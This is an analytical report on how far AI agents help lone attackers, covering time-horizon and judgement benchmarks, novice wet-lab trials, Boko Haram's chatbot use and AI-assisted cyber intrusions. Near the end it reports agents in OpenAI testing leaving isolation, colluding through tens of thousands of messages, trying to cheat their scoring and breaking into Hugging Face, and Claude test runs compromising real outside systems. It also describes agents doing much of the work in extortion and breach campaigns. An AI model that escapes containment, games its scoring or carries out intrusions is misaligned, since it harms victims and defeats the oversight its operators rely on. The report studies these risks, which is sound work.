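Now suppose that a volunteer can tell when a stage has gone wrong and lets the agent try up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing a stage rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, and the chance of completing all five rises to 51 per cent. The project is now about sixteen times as likely to succeed, although the volunteer hasn't done any of the work.

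Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. When METR tested an agent on tasks close to its time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. If the project's five stages follow the same pattern, with even odds on each attempt at a mixed stage, three attempts per stage give a 62.5 per cent chance of completing each stage and just under a 10 per cent chance of completing the project. Unlimited attempts would raise the project's chance to only about 13 per cent.

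| What happens when a stage fails | Chance that all five stages succeed |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 3% |
| A person notices, and up to three attempts are independent | 51% |
| A person notices, but some stages fail every time | 10% |

To do much better, the society needs someone who can say what went wrong or fix it. Both take knowledge of the subject, which a novice lacks. In the biology trial, novices often did worse than the models they used, partly because they couldn't recognise a good answer. An agent may therefore help a competent person more than a novice, at least on projects with several difficult stages.

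Dividing a project into smaller stages helps because a person or an automatic test can catch a mistake before the next stage depends on it. Without such checks, if a task exactly as long as the agent's time horizon is split into five equal parts, METR's formula with b = 1 gives the agent an 83 per cent chance of completing each part but only a 40 per cent chance of completing all five, which is no better than attempting the whole task at once. Agents also complete stages of a given length more reliably as their horizons grow, so the 3 per cent applies only to stages at the limit of what the agent can do.

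### Slow feedback and poor judgement

These measurements cover legitimate tasks, almost all of them digital. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. A software agent often learns within seconds that its code has failed, but in many real projects it takes weeks to discover a mistake.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November, agents working without help were completing 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The tasks may differ in other ways, but human direction probably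 explains much of the gap between a few days and a few hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the real figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Nine minutes seems hard to reconcile with agents finishing 41 per cent of freelance projects, so the results clearly depend heavily on which tasks are chosen and how success is defined. Still, 27 hours is probably far too high as a general measure of what agents can do unaided.

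Agents are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came closer. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

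*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests judgement in laboratory science, where feedback is slow. (LAB-Bench, the question set in the biology trial, is a different benchmark.) The study took 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave five agents the evidence available at the time, asked what to do next, and marked the answers against what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. Across all five, agents met 47 per cent of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21 per cent of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

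The low scores are partly due to the design. Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that proved too easy, which another good laboratory might not have done. The researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that agents need it. Still, in one follow-up test, they took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a single sentence that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. It then got all five right. They ran each only once, but five out of five is unlikely to be luck.

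The agent apparently had the knowledge but needed someone to tell it what mattered. An experienced scientist can do that in a sentence, but a novice working alone wouldn't know what to write. On a project with slow feedback, the novice could lose weeks, because the agent would confidently pursue the wrong option until the results came in.

### What a lone actor could hand over

Agents can plausibly supply persistence when the work is digital and mistakes show up quickly. They keep records, try again and don't get bored, and on such tasks they now do work that takes a skilled person days. Nobody has published a test of whether they could do the same for a violent project, where safeguards might also interrupt the work. The evidence gives much less reason to expect agents to sustain a project when its stages are physical, its results are slow, or nobody involved can recognise a mistake.

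Whether AI systems can supply resolve is largely untested. Their most important effect may come from doing tedious work rather than from companionship, because a person who hands that work to an agent needs less resolve and has fewer occasions to reconsider. This would matter most for attacks that can be carried out entirely through a computer. In a physical attack, the person still has to go through with it, and Chail changed his mind after he had finished his preparations.

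## Physical execution: from instructions to results

A person can have correct instructions, a workable plan and months of patience, and still fail because they lack the manual skill to do the work. For example, a chatbot will tell a beginner making a porcelain bowl that the clay has to be exactly in the middle of the wheel before the potter opens it up. But when the beginner pushes on the clay, it wobbles, and written instructions can't convey how the right amount of pressure feels.

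An AI agent can order materials, but a person still has to do the physical work, so one would expect AI systems to help less with physical execution than with information or planning. The evidence mostly supports this, though the best of it concerns models that are now more than a year old, and some of the failures had little to do with manual skill.

### What instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge includes bodily skill, such as a steady hand; perception, such as an experienced potter's ability to see that a rim is about to tear; and small habits that manuals leave out because their writers take them for granted. A language model may supply many of those habits if the user asks. It can help with perception if the user sends a photograph and the model reads it correctly. It can do little to help with bodily skill beyond recommending practice.

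Practice is slow and uses up materials. A potter learns whether a glaze worked only after firing it, and may not be able to tell whether a bowl cracked because of the clay, the drying or the kiln. Equipment is a separate obstacle, because even someone who knows exactly what to do can't fire porcelain in a kitchen oven. A lone attacker whose project needs unusual equipment or materials has to pay for them and find somewhere to work, and the law restricts many of the most dangerous materials.

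People normally acquire tacit knowledge by trial and error, which is practical when a mistake wastes only an afternoon. It is hardest to acquire for the projects that could do the most harm, because a mistake with something poisonous or explosive may injure or kill the person who makes it, or alert the neighbours, and so rule out a second attempt. An adviser can lower that danger by catching a mistake in time, or raise it by being confidently wrong.

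The lone bombers who had manuals and still killed almost nobody fit this account, but their cases don't show which obstacle stopped them. Identifying it requires an experiment.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, about half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

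Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core steps were keeping cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks tested whether participants could measure liquids and genetic material accurately.

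Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff told both groups what to achieve but almost nothing about how to do it. Participants had safety training but no protocols or lessons on the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

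The AI group used the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were turned off, so the trial came much closer than RAND's early planning study to measuring what the models could contribute. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

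On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse.

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by only one success on the core sequence, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. AI seems most likely to have helped with growing cells, where people with AI had a higher success rate, succeeded about six days sooner, and needed fewer attempts. The gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, and with that many comparisons, one may well look significant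 by luck.

People with AI also got further on tasks they didn't finish. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead. A better start still matters, because many people in the trial never got as far as seriously attempting the harder tasks, and real projects often fail in the same way.

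The participants themselves became less impressed with AI. Between the second and the eighth week, those who had the models came to think them less helpful, while those who didn't have them grew more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. That makes sense if tacit knowledge was a large part of the difficulty, since a video shows the movement that a paragraph can only describe. A chatbot might also have helped by looking at the work, but 40 per cent of the AI group never sent it a picture. (Those who used the models more, or sent more pictures, did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result.)

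### How much uplift the trial leaves room for

The trial found no effect on the core sequence, but it could easily have missed one. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of people without AI would complete the sequence and 40.4 per cent of people with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were far lower in both groups, and with so few successes it is difficult to tell whether one group did better than the other.

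The trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

The trial tells us more about the success rate than about the ratio between the groups. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true rate for similar novices using those models for eight weeks is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent, so the forecast of 27 per cent was much too high. The result is also strong evidence that a chatbot in 2025 could not turn an average undergraduate into a competent virologist over a summer.

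The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a ratio of success rates, like the uplift U defined earlier. There is about an 86 per cent probability that AI helped, and an effect above 2.6 is unlikely, but the interval also includes a reduction in success of about a quarter. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

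An uplift of 1.4 is well below the roughly 3.5-fold gain that novices made on written biology questions. Some of that gap exists because so many people in the unaided group grew cells that the uplift on that task could not have exceeded 1.8. The rest presumably reflects the difference between answering a question and doing the lab work.

In the unaided group, 55 per cent of people learned to grow cells with no mentor and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find this hard, because it requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Some of what experts call tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up than they suppose, at least for someone with a good laboratory, free materials and YouTube.

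Few lone attackers would have any of the first two. The trial was in some ways easier than working in secret, because it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA task, and never required participants to join the separate stages into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had to stop after eight weeks, could not study at home, and had no strong personal reason to succeed. Even with hourly pay and the promise of a bonus, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

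One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory. He suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well, which would mean the trial underestimated those effects. Even if it did, it quite likely overestimated how often novices succeed at all, because participants were given a laboratory for free.

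A smaller study suggests that AI helps more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a three-day task of getting common bacteria to produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

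With five people in each group, a gap at least that large in favour of AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of five succeeded in the other group, but the individual attempts it describes include only two successes.

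The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The version in the final study didn't seem to do this, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time reading them. Both problems come from advice based on the general procedure rather than the particular lab, and a human mentor at the bench has neither problem.

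### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) makes less convincing the natural reading of Active Site's trial, that novices had good advice but lacked the skill to use it. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose suitable components from a list and a method for combining them. These choices take a computer and some thought but no laboratory skill, so an AI model ought to help with them.

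According to the original figures, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 people, 21 per cent of the 56, completed the task. If the other 44 had the right materials and still failed, the obvious explanation seems to be that they lacked manual skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several sets of components, of which only some were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a combination that could not work, and another four had chosen the right components but the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable starting point, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

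Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31, about two-thirds, were attempting something that no amount of skill could have made work. The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice about these choices, though they may not have caused all 31 failures, since a participant may have misread a good answer or never asked. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently made errors on this task, which was the only one of the five where the AI group did not do better. We would expect that result if bad advice was cancelling out the benefits of good advice.

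If all 60 had started from a workable choice and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well are likely to be more careful at the bench too, so the others might have failed anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41 per cent as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate.

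Tacit knowledge remains a barrier in the reanalysis. Of the 29 people with a workable starting point, 17 failed despite unlimited attempts at a simplified task in a well-equipped laboratory. The reanalysis also shows that the trial mixed failures caused by poor hands-on skill with failures caused by wrong advice. The distinction matters for forecasting because a new model can eliminate wrong advice, while novices' hands-on skill will be about the same next year.

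Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know enough to ask a good question.

Better advice may not lead to better results, though, and only a new trial can show how much it helps. If novices with correct advice still fail at the bench, tacit knowledge is a strong barrier that may last for years. If many more of them succeed, the low success rate in 2025 was largely due to the limits of that year's models. Both outcomes seem possible, and few other experiments would be as informative about what lone actors could do with AI.

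A repeat would also be easier to plan, because the researchers now know roughly how often unaided novices succeed. If current models doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13 per cent, the trial would still need around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If they raised it to the 27 per cent that the forecasters had predicted, 75 in each group would very probably be enough.

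The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Its co-author at METR argues that staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. He would like trials to run about every six months. Companies released four new leading models during his trial, so the results of a single trial will always be slightly out of date.

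### Seeing what went wrong

Someone who works alone also has to judge whether each step succeeded. A novice may mistake a failed result for a success and carry on, or throw away a good one. AI could make up for some of this inexperience if it can interpret what the user shows it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which tests this ability with 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks include photographs of laboratory plates, microscope images and instrument readings. The agent has to notice errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

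GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the available points, a large improvement on the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.8 per cent. A novice with Astra would clearly be better able to interpret what they see than one without it. But OpenAI warns that the higher score doesn't mean the model's judgement is reliable in a laboratory. It says the model is weak at reading images, checking results against controls (comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked), and applying what is known about the particular experiment.

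Two of the mistakes DeepTech describes illustrate this. In one task, Astra correctly saw that the samples fell into two groups, but it mixed up which group was which and picked the wrong sample. In another, it overcounted the bacterial colonies on a plate by about 12 per cent. It missed some colonies and counted some empty spots, and because these errors partly cancelled out, the 12 per cent figure understates how much it miscounted.

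An expert would probably catch either mistake by glancing at the plate, but a novice who relies on the agent because they can't read the plate would not. The test data also came from a professional laboratory, and a beginner's failures may look stranger than any in that data.

### A group that could afford to fail

A group can also get round these difficulties by letting many people try. *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a July 2026 study by the University of Cambridge researcher Juelich, gives an unusually detailed picture of this in Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and improve explosive devices.

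One faction used AI to work out how its fighters could jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, as in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

Suppose those 26 were everyone who tried, and that each rider faced the same odds. One person acting alone would then have had a 31 per cent chance of making the jump and a 69 per cent chance of dying. If n people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

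P = 1 − (18/26)ⁿ,

which comes to about 97 per cent for ten riders. The advice could be identical in both cases. The group succeeds because it has more people, somewhere to practise, and commanders who will accept deaths in training. The survivors can also teach the next rider what the AI could not. A lone actor who dies on the first attempt has learned nothing that anyone can use.

Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." He may be right about some tasks, such as maintaining a weapon that someone else built. But the motorcycle story suggests that, for a physical skill, AI gave the group an idea to try and the group still had to go through most of the trial and error.

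The group also organised its use of AI in ways that one person could not. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes dedicated teams of five to 20 people who asked the models questions and passed the answers to fighters. Islamic State operatives trained one faction in person and online from about 2023, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders allowed only trusted and trained people to use the tools, and Juelich thinks AI has become a capability of the organisation. A novice at home has the same chatbot but nobody to train them, check the answers or do the work.

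Boko Haram has territory, money and outside trainers, but it has not yet used AI to get beyond guns, bombs and drones. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, which Juelich treats as a warning. But a lone actor would presumably find it even harder to use AI to get beyond conventional weapons.

All of this is testimony, mostly about 2024, from former members who may exaggerate how advanced their group was or play down what they did themselves. It isn't certain how long after the events they were interviewed. Small Wars Journal dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, and the Washington Examiner to 2025 and 2026. The later dates seem more likely for at least some of the interviews, because ADF Magazine says that the interviewees, who included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, were last involved with the groups in 2024.

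The sample could hardly be representative either. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich told a reporter that it is generally hard to get people to talk about this, and that she managed it only because she had worked on the case for almost a decade. That is a good reason to take her access seriously, but it also means she heard from people who had left, survived and come to trust her. The fighters for whom the advice worked worst are the least likely to be among them.

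The interviews' main limitation is that they have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the same operations would have gone without AI. Juelich's view is stronger than the interviews' evidence of uplift can justify. She calls terrorist use of AI "a present and growing national security threat" in a statement quoted in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The accounts of 27 people from both factions are fairly persuasive evidence for the narrower claim that terrorists use AI for operations as well as propaganda.

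### Hired hands and robots

People who lack a skill can sometimes pay someone who has it. For example, a beginner who can't make a porcelain bowl can commission one from a potter. An AI agent might then matter less for teaching skills than for directing the skilled people or machines that do the physical work.

This already works for legitimate science. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a test by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory procedure, human scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose the next changes. The trained scientists had none of the problems that held back Active Site's novices. But they knew what they were making and for whom, and they could have stopped at any point.

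Anyone a lone attacker hires could also expose the plan, which is the main reason to doubt that hired help removes the barrier. A contract laboratory, which does experiments for paying customers, has the equipment and trained staff, but those staff may recognise a dangerous request, and the laboratory has records of who made it. Kempkey and colleagues point out that every conversation with a human mentor risks exposure, and the same applies to contractors. There seems to be no public study of how often such firms would notice a dangerous request, so the strength of this protection is unknown.

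Robots are a more interesting possibility, because a person doing the same work might ask what it is for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the model sent its designs from San Francisco to robots in Boston, analysed the results and proposed new experiments, in cycles of about an hour. Over two months the robots tested more than 36,000 recipes, more than a novice or an expert could have tested by hand.

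The success depended on a task that suits robots: running many small variations on one well-understood reaction, each with a measurable result. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a broader test, came out two days after BioBasicsBench. A team from more than a dozen laboratories connected seven AI models to two real automated laboratories and let them run 4,079 experiments. The tasks were harmless, such as mixing ingredients to match a target colour, and in most of them a model had 12 rounds to succeed.

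The models did far worse with real equipment than in simulation. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on simulated optimisation tasks and 16.46 on real ones. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients met the strict standard. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met it, as did 15 runs on the corresponding task in Singapore. The share of satisfactory attempts at measuring out a liquid fell from 86.9 to 32.9 per cent as the liquid got thicker.

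In 20 runs, the equipment began measuring liquids slightly inaccurately partway through, and nobody told the model. The models returned to the target in 12 runs. Gemini, which had the best score for optimising real experiments, failed to recover in all three of its runs. Claude detected that an old recipe was now giving a different result and inferred that something had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi also detected the different result but attributed it to noise.

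A technician with a few years' experience would probably have suspected the equipment and tested it. So automated laboratories also lack part of tacit knowledge, and that part is more about knowing how instruments malfunction than about manual skill. This gap may close, since 12 recoveries out of 20 is a respectable start and most of the weaknesses are in judgement, which has improved quickly in other fields.

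The harder obstacle for a lone actor is access. The robots in these studies belong to companies and universities, and somebody has to load, supply and repair them. A person who uses them remotely has the same exposure as a customer of any contract laboratory. To avoid that, they would have to build an automated laboratory at home, which takes more skill than most of the experiments it would run. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold once AI models come with tools that automate laboratory work. For now, those tools help people who already have a laboratory much more than people who don't.

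## Cyber execution: when the agent can carry out the act

A physical attack still requires someone to handle the materials and be present, but an attack on computer systems may consist entirely of commands that an agent can issue itself. If AI agents completely close any capability gap, this will probably be the first. The evidence is also unusually direct, because investigators have recovered the working files of offenders who used agents. Most of those offenders wanted money, though, and stealing from companies is very different from killing people.

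### Why computer work suits agents

If a sailing club wants to move its website to a new hosting company, an agent with the passwords can copy the files, change the settings, open the new site, notice any missing photographs and repair the links. A volunteer only has to choose the company and look at the result. No part of the job needs manual skill, so the volunteer's inexperience matters only if the agent gets stuck or reports success when the site is broken.

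Feedback is also fast, as in most software work, and attempts are cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents against a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. Spending more on an attempt can make a large difference. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on attack tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus Research gave it five times the budget.

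Failure is much less damaging than it was for Boko Haram's motorcyclists. A person with an agent can fail thousands of times and lose only a little money, provided nobody traces the attempts. Individuals can therefore use trial and error, which used to favour groups.

### What single operators have done

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, one person or a very small team used AI to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion campaign that a criminal ran with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, covers a campaign against firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm OALABS of more than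 1,000 agent sessions recovered from a hacked server. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, studied AI records that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) gives the number of victims in one of the Talos cases.

| Case | Operator's apparent skill | Reach | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 (Anthropic) | One person, skilled | Potentially at least 17 organisations in a month | Data stolen and ransoms demanded; Anthropic banned the accounts |
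| Firewalls, January to February 2026 (AWS) | One person or a small group, low to medium skill | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Account databases copied at several organisations; no ransomware reported |
| Company breaches, reported June 2026 (Help Net Security) | One person, low skill | At least 14 companies | Data stolen; no sign in the logs that he made money |
| Theft of login details, reported August 2026 (Cisco Talos) | One person, a weak programmer but a competent operator | 54 systems, after scanning 9,180 | Login details and source code stolen |

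The reach figures count different things. One organisation may own many firewalls, so 600 devices means fewer than 600 victims.

In the extortion case, the agent did much of the technical work and made some of the decisions. It chose which data to take, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and the victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic's account mentions no payments. The person supplied the aim and a file of preferred methods, which suggests they already knew how to carry out such attacks. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can multiply a skilled criminal's output, but weak evidence of what one can do for a beginner.

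The man in the OALABS study was much closer to a beginner. He often gave the agent a single vague instruction and left it to find weak points, write the code, check that it had got in and collect the data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill he appeared to lack. Refusals hardly slowed him, since the two agents he used raised only ten policy blocks between them in all those sessions.

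The firewall campaign was wider but shallower. The operator used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plans, and took over about 15 devices a day for more than five weeks. Amazon thinks this would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. But Amazon did not see the operator exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The campaign worked because the owners had weak passwords, no two-factor authentication, and controls that anyone could reach from the internet.

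The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the operator struggled when a network didn't match them. They couldn't work out why an attempt had failed or think of another approach, so they moved on to an easier victim. In their notes on one organisation, the operator conceded that its important systems were well protected.

Novices in the biology trials had similar trouble. Even with good advice, they could not tell what had gone wrong. This may be easier to overcome on a computer. Amazon's operator often read the AI's plans and tried to apply them to the target. An agent that runs the commands itself also sees the result, and can try something else without its user understanding either attempt. The OALABS attacker worked more like this, and seems to have known even less than Amazon's operator.

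### How much the person's skill still matters

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Individuals, including a politically motivated hacker, kept up campaigns against several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the operations, agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

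Cisco Talos came close to the opposite conclusion, finding that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Novices could produce working malicious tools, but the tools did little and the novices couldn't improve them. Experienced attackers built systems that found previously unknown software flaws.

One of the Talos cases, a bulk email operation, illustrates the difference. Its operator knew a great deal about email but little about programming, and left almost all the building and repair work to an AI agent. This gave him a large platform he could not have built himself, but it broke constantly. In a substantial share of the recorded sessions, the agent was fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. The operator noticed many of the faults because he knew what plausible email statistics looked like, whereas a complete beginner might have believed the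 figures.

Both collections of cases are selective. Anthropic chose the most notable misuse of its own models, which over-represents attackers who achieved something. Talos saw only people careless enough to leave their records exposed, which probably over-represents the less able. Anthropic also compares today's attackers with the teams that similar operations used to need, while Talos compares them with one another. AI could easily help all attackers and help experts most, in which case both conclusions would be right.

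On novices, however, Anthropic's conclusion goes further than its most detailed examples support. One involves a Russian espionage operator, and another involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal collective, whom Anthropic counts among "advanced threat actors". Some of the "novices" in this literature are not quite novices either. Axios describes the man who stole data from 54 systems as a novice-to-intermediate software developer, but Talos also rated him as intermediate at running intrusions. AI made up for his weak programming, but he already knew what to do with the programs.

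None of the four incidents has a comparison group. Anthropic acknowledges that opportunistic criminals were scanning the internet for badly protected systems well before they had AI, so some of those 600 firewalls might have been breached anyway. Amazon's judgement about the size of team required is informed and probably good, but it is not a measurement of uplift.

A controlled trial could provide that measurement, and computer crime is unusually well suited to one. Biology trials have to use written plans or harmless substitutes, but security researchers can build a private network and let novices carry out an entire attack on it without a real victim. Some novices would have an agent, and the others would have only the internet.

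AISI's tests, by contrast, measure what the AI can do alone. One set has 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight normally require a person with ten years' experience. A longer test, the simulated company network, has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

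Even a novice who only chooses the target can get a worse result than the AI's own score, by picking a hopeless target, interrupting an approach that was working, or believing a false report of success. AISI's test network is also easier than many real ones, because the agent starts with access to it, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The results therefore overstate what an agent could do to a well-run company, though perhaps not by much for one whose network nobody monitors.

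### Two break-ins without a novice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began looking for ways to cheat on their tasks, some of which had accidentally been made impossible. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

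The agents' cooperation matters most for lone actors, because the software supplied a division of labour that a lone actor otherwise lacks. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

But the incident doesn't show what one person could do with agents. The agents included an unreleased model, ran in huge numbers on a leading AI company's computers, and chose the target themselves. According to Cisco Talos, OpenAI had relaxed the agents' safeguards for the test. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which gives some idea of the scale. A lone actor would have to pay for a large team of agents and keep them on task, and even OpenAI failed to keep its own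 agents on task.

METR's figures are also approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees the Hugging Face break-in as more a failure of containment than a story about attackers. He reports that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had compromised the real systems of outside organisations. The tests weren't supposed to touch real systems, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they do show that the break-in was not the only one of its kind.

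In October 2026, agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). The agents exploited weaknesses in third-party commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached salary details, meeting records and internal chats, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Washington Post's account. They did not reach model weights, the code of the AI systems, or customers' conversations with the models.

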